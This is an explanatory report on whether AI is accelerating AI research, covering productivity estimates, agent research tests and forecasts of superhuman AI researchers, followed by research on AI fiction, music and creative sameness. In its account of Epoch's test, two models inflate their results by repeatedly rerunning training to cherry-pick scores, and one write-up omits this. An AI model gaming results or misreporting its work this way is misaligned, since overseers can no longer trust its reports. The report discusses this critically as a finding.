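The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep.

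It is harder to establish that AI caused the acceleration. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training late, which would explain some of the change in 2025 even if AI hadn't sped up research. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large role that year, but it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. However, one researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

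Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the withheld material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's conclusion still deserves some trust because, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

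In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR treats such polls as very loose evidence. Research may also speed up by less than coding does if people still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### A randomized trial on one task

In principle, a randomized trial can measure AI's effect without relying on a company's own account. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR started another trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its results unreliable, for reasons they give in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers AI helped most were probably the most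 likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up would be too low. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer used several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

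This figure compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. For example, if people would have needed twelve hours without AI, Fable 5 made them 12/4.4 = 2.7 times as fast. But this was a small first trial on a task that suits AI well, because METR had already chosen the goal and anyone can check a script's running time by running it. The result supports the first step of the loop, that newer models make technical work faster. It doesn't show how much faster a company finds better algorithms with their help.

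### Giving agents the whole project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a new training method on their own. Epoch chose a recent paper on a method that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the paper. Epoch gave each one 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked it to beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared each model's improvement with the paper's.

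On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which Fable 5's notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its average. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs. A company that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

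The comparison is demanding because many of researchers' own attempts fail, and they usually publish the methods that worked. But finding the idea wasn't the models' only difficulty, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better and still didn't match it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research with no fixed score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

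The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though people had to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators on the project had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The failures were mostly errors of judgement. One agent planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after about five. The AI reviewers the agents consulted found many of the flaws the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Unlike Epoch's agents, they didn't inflate their results, and they gave up ambitious claims when the experiments failed.

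Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and found much the same problems, which makes it less likely that the original software caused them. They couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate what it can do.

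These failures are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because people there choose the questions and notice when an approach isn't working. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. So the evidence better supports the view that AI greatly speeds up human researchers than the view that it can do research without them. The forecasts differ mainly on how soon that speed-up will lead to research without humans.

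### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

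METR's assessment was their biggest single reason. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress about 2^0.8 = 1.7 times as fast, the figure they use. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
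| Extend the growth in the speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use information about the same company. If METR's 80% is too high, several of the dates are too early. In the group's full model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was also less than 4%, even with the most aggressive settings, so either the model or the new estimate may be wrong.

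Their forecasts have moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after models had improved faster than expected. Kwa (2026) gave a later date in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, using a model with only eight parameters, but published the forecast in February, before most of this evidence existed.

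The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, like the AI Futures Project, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics. His argument therefore doesn't depend on METR's redacted evidence, but it assumes that success in mathematics will carry over to research where no program can check the answer.

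The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, and gave a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil and Barnett for the argument that a shortage of computing power could hold back the acceleration. If so, a company with very fast AI researchers would still progress only as fast as it could run experiments.

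The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because full automation is much harder to reach than a superhuman AI researcher. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% is for reaching a similar milestone a year earlier. The probabilities still differ a lot, but under both forecasts the outcome is a serious possibility within about two years.

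### What would favor each forecast

Comparing how fast researchers work with how fast the models improve can help show whether computing power is the bottleneck. If staff report ever larger speed-ups but the models improve no faster, that supports Erdil's view. If the models improve at an ever faster rate while computing power grows at its old rate, researchers are finding ways around the shortage, as the AI Futures Project expects.

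Repeating the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues with new unpublished papers would show whether agents' judgement is catching up. Agents that regularly matched the human method, or wrote papers the original researchers would accept, would be strong evidence for both Patel's dates and the AI Futures Project's. If agents in late 2027 still do engineering well but choose poor questions, people will remain necessary for longer than either forecast assumes. Better results in mathematics alone wouldn't settle this, because a proof checker gives a model much quicker feedback than an AI experiment does.

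Release dates and scores can help show whether the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is cancelling out the speedup from AI. Anthropic's best internal score rose by 10.5 points between August and November 2026. If the next gains of that size take two months and then six weeks, the feedback loop is accelerating. If they keep taking three months, AI may have raised the pace only once. Longer gaps would suggest that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is speeding up research. Forecasters would need to see several gains in a row, because a point doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

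These possibilities lead to very different time horizons for November 2027. METR's recent doubling time gives about 270 hours. If the pace of progress rose steadily over the year until it had doubled again, the horizon would reach about 760 hours. If the pace fell to half its recent rate, the horizon would reach only about 90 hours. The recent trend already includes whatever help AI gave in 2026, so a forecaster shouldn't count that help again. But further acceleration is now likely enough to justify raising the chance of a horizon above 270 hours from 20% to perhaps 30%, while keeping the median near 140 hours.

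## Judging and forecasting creative work

No program can decide whether a story is good, and readers often disagree about it. Someone who claims that AI can or can't write fiction may be answering any of four questions: whether people can tell that a machine wrote it, whether they like it, whether experts think it is good, and whether it is new. The answers differ, sometimes within a single experiment.

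The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of producing something new. A writer can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, such as by setting a detective story in a monastery. A composer can explore an established style by writing a new fugue that follows its rules. Or an artist can transform the rules, as composers did when they stopped writing in a key, and make works possible that would have made no sense before.

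Most experiments have a model write a poem in a known poet's style or a short story in a familiar genre. These tasks can show how well it combines ideas and explores an existing style or genre, but not whether it can transform one.

### Can people tell, and which do they like?

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 to imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five poems for each. 1,634 people each read five real poems by one of the poets and five imitations. They correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they judged the AI's poems to be human more often than the real ones.

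In another experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems. They scored the AI poems about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, though not significantly higher for originality. Most people in the first experiment rarely read poetry, and two-thirds didn't know their assigned poet at all. Porter and Machery think such readers like poems that are easy to understand, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for incoherence from an AI.

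The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed about the poems' quality in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). Both sides could be right, since people who seldom read poetry may enjoy a poem that an experienced reader finds banal. The comparison also used only five AI poems and five human ones. If those poems happened to be unrepresentative, adding more readers wouldn't correct the result.

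Studies of short fiction have found similar results. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave 1,498 people either a human story or one by ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI story higher and found it more absorbing. Another 905 people read both kinds and guessed which was which no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction didn't. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the researchers had 1,682 participants read six stories each.

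The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell the AI's stories from the human ones and preferred the AI's.

A test with a handful of stories mostly shows how those particular stories compare. To support a claim about AI fiction in general, researchers need many stories from each source and must choose the human and AI stories the same way. For example, comparing the best of twenty AI attempts with a random human story would favor the AI.

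People also have trouble identifying AI music. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) asked listeners which of two songs was made by a human and which by AI. They did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but they did better when the two songs were similar, presumably because differences in genre no longer distracted them from the voice and the recording. The human songs came from independent artists on a free music site, so the test doesn't show how AI songs compare with hits.

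In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, viewers couldn't reliably tell AI images from human-made ones, and they preferred the AI images to the human-made images the researchers had selected.

Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after accusations of using AI. If readers do no better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing, a reader's impression is almost worthless as evidence against an author.

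### What a label does

Researchers measure the effect of an AI label by giving everyone the same text and changing only what they say about its author. Justin Berg and two co-authors ran 16 such experiments with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers were told that AI was involved. The researchers tried giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop in ratings.

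*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words, then told readers that the author was a person, that it was Claude, or nothing about the author. Among 254 readers, the average ratings were 4.72 for the human label, 4.52 for the AI label and 4.37 for no label, with no significant difference.

The two results are compatible. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 4%, and the published averages and spreads give it a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 points. A 6.2% penalty would be 0.29 points, well inside that interval. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size Berg found.

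Labels had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought the story took. They typically guessed that it took 148 minutes to write if they thought a person wrote it, and six minutes if they thought Claude did. Those who guessed more work enjoyed the story more, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

A lower rating may not mean lower sales. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, Abel and Johnson gave people the first half of an AI story and measured how much of their pay they would give up, or how much tedious transcription they would do, to read the rest. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it lower but spent just as much money or effort. A publisher trying to predict sales should therefore measure how much people pay or whether they finish reading, as well as how they rate the work.

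### What expert readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers trained in master's programs in creative writing. The models and writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, and no writer judged their own work.

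For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on everything the author had published. This reversed the experts' preference. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage:

| Readers | Question | Ordinary model with a prompt | Model trained on the author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
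| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratios look more dramatic than these percentages because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. At 58%, the ordinary odds are 0.58/0.42 = 1.38, and the odds ratio is about 1.9. The percentages for prompted models come from reversing that calculation.

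The experts slightly preferred the trained model's writing, with a 95% interval from 52% to 63%, and much more clearly preferred its imitation of style. A later account, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports somewhat larger margins. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases against prompted models, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases after the extra training. In interviews, the writers described losing confidence in their own taste after learning what they had preferred.

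Fine-tuning a model on one author's work seems to have worked partly by removing habits such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Producing the text cost a median of $81 per author. The result didn't depend much on how many books the author had written.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI prose must sound like AI. It doesn't show that AI can write a novel experts would admire, because the researchers specified what each passage should contain, and 450 words are too few to test whether a plot holds together. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be their strength. In Boden's terms, the model explored a style that a human author had already created.

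General readers preferred the writing of prompted models, but experts rejected it nearly three times out of four. A company that trained its models on general readers' votes would therefore reward writing that experts dislike.

### Why the outputs resemble one another

Scoring stories one at a time doesn't show how similar they are to each other. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured both quality and similarity. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

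Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure of whether the story suited its audience and might become a publishable book. Writers who had scored as less creative on an earlier word test gained the most. Their stories were rated up to 26.6% better written, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. With one AI idea, similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. The scores of stories people wrote alone covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the rise was about a tenth of that range. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, even though readers as a group got less variety.

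Preference training probably causes much of the sameness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar, typical text, a tendency called typicality bias. To see its effect, suppose training shifts a model's probabilities according to a common formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

Here r is the score that training rewards, and β controls how close the model must stay to its earlier behavior. If people add a bonus for familiarity equal to a × ln(old probability), then among equally good answers the formula becomes

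new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a/β).

Suppose a model chooses among three equally good names for a lighthouse keeper, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a/β is 2. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The model now uses the most likely name in 780 stories out of 1,000 instead of 500, although nobody thought that name was better.

Repetition in the training data adds to the problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety and that the later preference stage reduced it. After that stage, all the answers to a question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. That test asks factual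 questions, where different answers would often be wrong, but the same training can also make a chatbot's stories repetitive.

People who write with a chatbot pick up some of the sameness of its writing. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with a preference-trained model were less varied than those they wrote with a base model. Poems written by GPT show a similar sameness. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones, in which the GPT poems relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we".

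### Measuring and reducing sameness

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Its main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", for which it reported that the answers fell into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that they did not fall into two groups.

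Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. The original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after they used a stricter baseline, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists.

A better baseline is what people write for the same request. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared models with human teachers on mathematics problems and feedback on essays. The models' texts were 78% more similar to one another in wording, and 51% more similar in meaning, than the teachers' were. These tasks don't involve writing stories, but they are open-ended, and the comparison with people makes the evidence that models write alike much stronger.

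Several remedies work to some extent. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This brings out answers that the model would rarely give if asked for just one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists training methods with the same aim, including one that keeps good but rare answers and another that rewards surprise. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) instead adjusts the model's weights. When six models were asked to name words as different from one another as possible, their ten most common words made up 25.5% of their output, with "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" common in all three model families. The adjustment cut that share by 10.2 percentage points.

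It is less clear whether such remedies produce new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased measured variety, but Tan and colleagues found that it mostly changed the surface of the text and that the models kept using the same few kinds of exercise. Both findings can be true, because stories can differ in every sentence and still have the same plot.

AI can make a group's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection, though not better ideas. AI ideas may add variety when people would otherwise copy one another, and reduce it when each person would have started from something different.

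An editor can check a model's variety by giving it the same brief fifty times and giving that brief once to each of twenty writers. The editor then counts how many of the writers' stories share a name, a setting or an ending with another story in the set, and does the same for random sets of twenty AI stories. The sets need to be the same size because repeats become more common as a collection grows.

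### What the market figures show

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,419 self-published genre e-books, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026 and sold on Amazon. It is the source for Todd's claim that about 20% of books are more than a quarter AI-generated and bring in about 10% of revenue. Todd's claim is about books in general, but the sample leaves out nearly all traditionally published books.

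The researchers ran each book through Pangram and counted the passages that it didn't label as human:

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of passages | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% of passages | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book in the last row sold about half as many copies as the average book with no AI text. These figures cover each book's first months on sale and combine the whole period, so they don't show growth over time. Books with substantial AI text went from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 in its first year. None of the books disclosed any use of AI, so buyers could not have been reacting to an AI label.

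*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained some AI text. The estimate is based on short previews and covers a different set of books and a later period than the 37% in the table.

The detector can flag human writing and miss AI writing. Its reported false-positive rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each passage, a human book of 300 passages would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, which would put it in the middle row. False alarms would almost never put a human book in the bottom row. The detector missed nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models in the 2025 experiment, so the top row may include books by skilled users of AI. A person may also have written a flagged passage and had AI revise it.

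Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI books dilute the market, leaving less money for each book. Some of their evidence overstates this. They report that the number of released books grew 38-fold while revenue grew only ninefold, but their book count is a running total that starts in January 2023. Even at a constant publishing rate, that total would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters.

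Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven, so low-selling AI books can't be the whole explanation. The exception was a group made up of fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per book rose by 35%. That fits the dilution explanation, but the evidence is observational, and genres differ in many other ways.

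The gap between supply and demand is much larger in music. By October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, a large share of all uploads. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, with people using software to play tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still held, real listeners' plays of AI-generated tracks would make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

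Low demand is only one reason for the small share. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most listeners never come across them. Most human tracks also have very few listeners. A fairer test would recommend new AI and human tracks equally often, without labels, and count how many people replay them.

Chart entries have the opposite weakness, because they record only rare successes. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with a few thousand sales. Its ranking shows that an AI song can find paying fans, but not that it can compete with the songs most people hear.

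### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him and that a person's original work may also grow from what others taught them.

Lovelace's argument applies well to a machine whose programmer specifies every step. It applies less well to language models, because their developers choose the training data and the scoring but can't say which weights produce a particular story. A modern version of the objection is that models only rearrange what people have written. The proofs of 2026 refute the strongest form of that claim, but the Riemann proof relies on decades of existing number theory, which seems closer to what Boden calls combining and exploring than to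 transforming.

For fiction, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book's text reuses rare phrases, defined as those of at least five words that appear in no more than five earlier books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 41.6% of the text in bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37.2% in bestsellers with none and 19.1% in books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. This overlap doesn't prove copying. The gap between human bestsellers and prize books was about four times as large as the gap between AI and human bestsellers, so much of what looks derivative in AI fiction may be typical of the kind of book people are using AI to write.

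The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2024 that art comes from a very large number of choices. By his estimate, a writer makes roughly 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, while a short prompt contains few. The model has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices of other writers or by imitating someone's style.

The research on sameness supports Chiang's prediction about averaging, at least for short prompts to ordinary chatbots. But people can add choices by rejecting drafts, rewriting scenes or training a model on selected books. Chiang accepts that an artist who does enough such work could make art with AI. The experiment with fine-tuned models shows that imitation can satisfy expert readers, at least for a page or two.

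Chiang also argues that a model has nothing it wants to communicate. This objection is about whether its output counts as art, which a blind test can't settle. Many readers seem to partly agree with him, since they rate the same story lower when they believe a machine wrote it. The objection matters for forecasting mainly if AI text is labeled. If shops had to disclose it, some readers would avoid it however good it was.

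### Survey dates and what happened

In the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and co-authors, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could write a book good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2049. They expected a song good enough for the US Top 40 by about 2028. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for the book was more than a decade earlier. Researchers in the 2023 survey also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work.

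The song forecasts look about right so far. Listeners in 2025 couldn't tell AI songs from independent artists' songs in random pairs, although that is an easier standard than matching a star. An AI act had also topped a minor chart by then. The 2016 book forecast looks far too late, although no one can say that AI has reached that milestone. The e-book that sold 80,431 copies averaged about 1,500 a week in its first year, while a place on the *Times* list usually takes several thousand in one week. People may also have planned and edited that book, whereas the forecast was for a system that writes one itself.

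The wording "good enough" makes both milestones hard to score. A book's place on the list depends on its marketing, its author's reputation and where it is sold, as well as its writing. A clearer question would be whether a panel of editors who can't see the authors' names would buy as many AI novels as human ones from the same pile of submissions.

### How weak feedback affects the pace

Two readers often disagree about the quality of a piece of writing, whereas a proof checker returns the same result every time. In the 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, agreement about the quality of the prompted models' writing was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If readers choose each side about equally often, two experts agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

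Suppose one passage in each pair really is better, and each reader independently picks it with probability q. Two readers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

The agreement rates imply that q is about 82% for an expert and 64% for a general reader. A developer would need five experts or about thirty general readers for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time. These estimates are optimistic, because low agreement may reflect real differences in taste, which adding more votes would not remove.

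Length makes the problem worse. At 250 words a minute, thirty people can compare two 450-word passages in less than two hours of combined reading. Comparing two 100,000-word novels would take them 400 hours. Developers can therefore collect over 200 times as many judgements of passages as of novels for the same money, but readers can't tell from a passage whether a novel's ending works.

Other signals are easier to collect, but each rewards something slightly different. Marketing and familiar plots raise sales. A model trained to imitate expert judges would be fast, but a model trained to write could learn to exploit its mistakes. Todd points to steady improvement on Text Arena, where people compare creative writing by different models side by side, and to a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Both support Todd's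 argument that weak feedback slows progress without stopping it. But both measure what pleases people in a short sample, where typicality bias is likely to be strongest.

Progress should be fastest on short pieces for general readers, where several blind tests already favor AI. Short literary passages should come next, since experts slightly preferred those by fine-tuned models to human ones in 2025. Whole novels will probably take longer, because testing one well takes hundreds of hours. A reasonable forecast is a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 a panel of experts, not told who wrote what, will like complete AI novels as much as newly published human ones.

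In the Amazon sample, the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose by about six percentage points a year. If that pace continues, the share would grow from 20% in mid-2026 to about 29% by the end of 2027. The measured share could be lower if AI text is better hidden or a rule requires labels, and it could reach 40% if adoption speeds up.

The sameness of chatbots' creative writing passes two of the three checks for a weakness that won't last, because its main cause is known and users can reduce it with better prompts or extra training. But no one has shown that it is shrinking in ordinary chatbots. Developers also have only a modest reason to fix it, since a user who asks for one story doesn't see how similar it is to the stories other users get. Sameness will probably persist in default settings even as specialist writing tools improve.

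There is no good basis for predicting when language models will achieve what Boden calls transformational creativity. A new style usually looks like a mistake until other artists take it up, which can take years. The readers who preferred ChatGPT's rhymes to T. S. Eliot would be poor judges of a new style, and a model trained on their votes would learn to avoid producing one.
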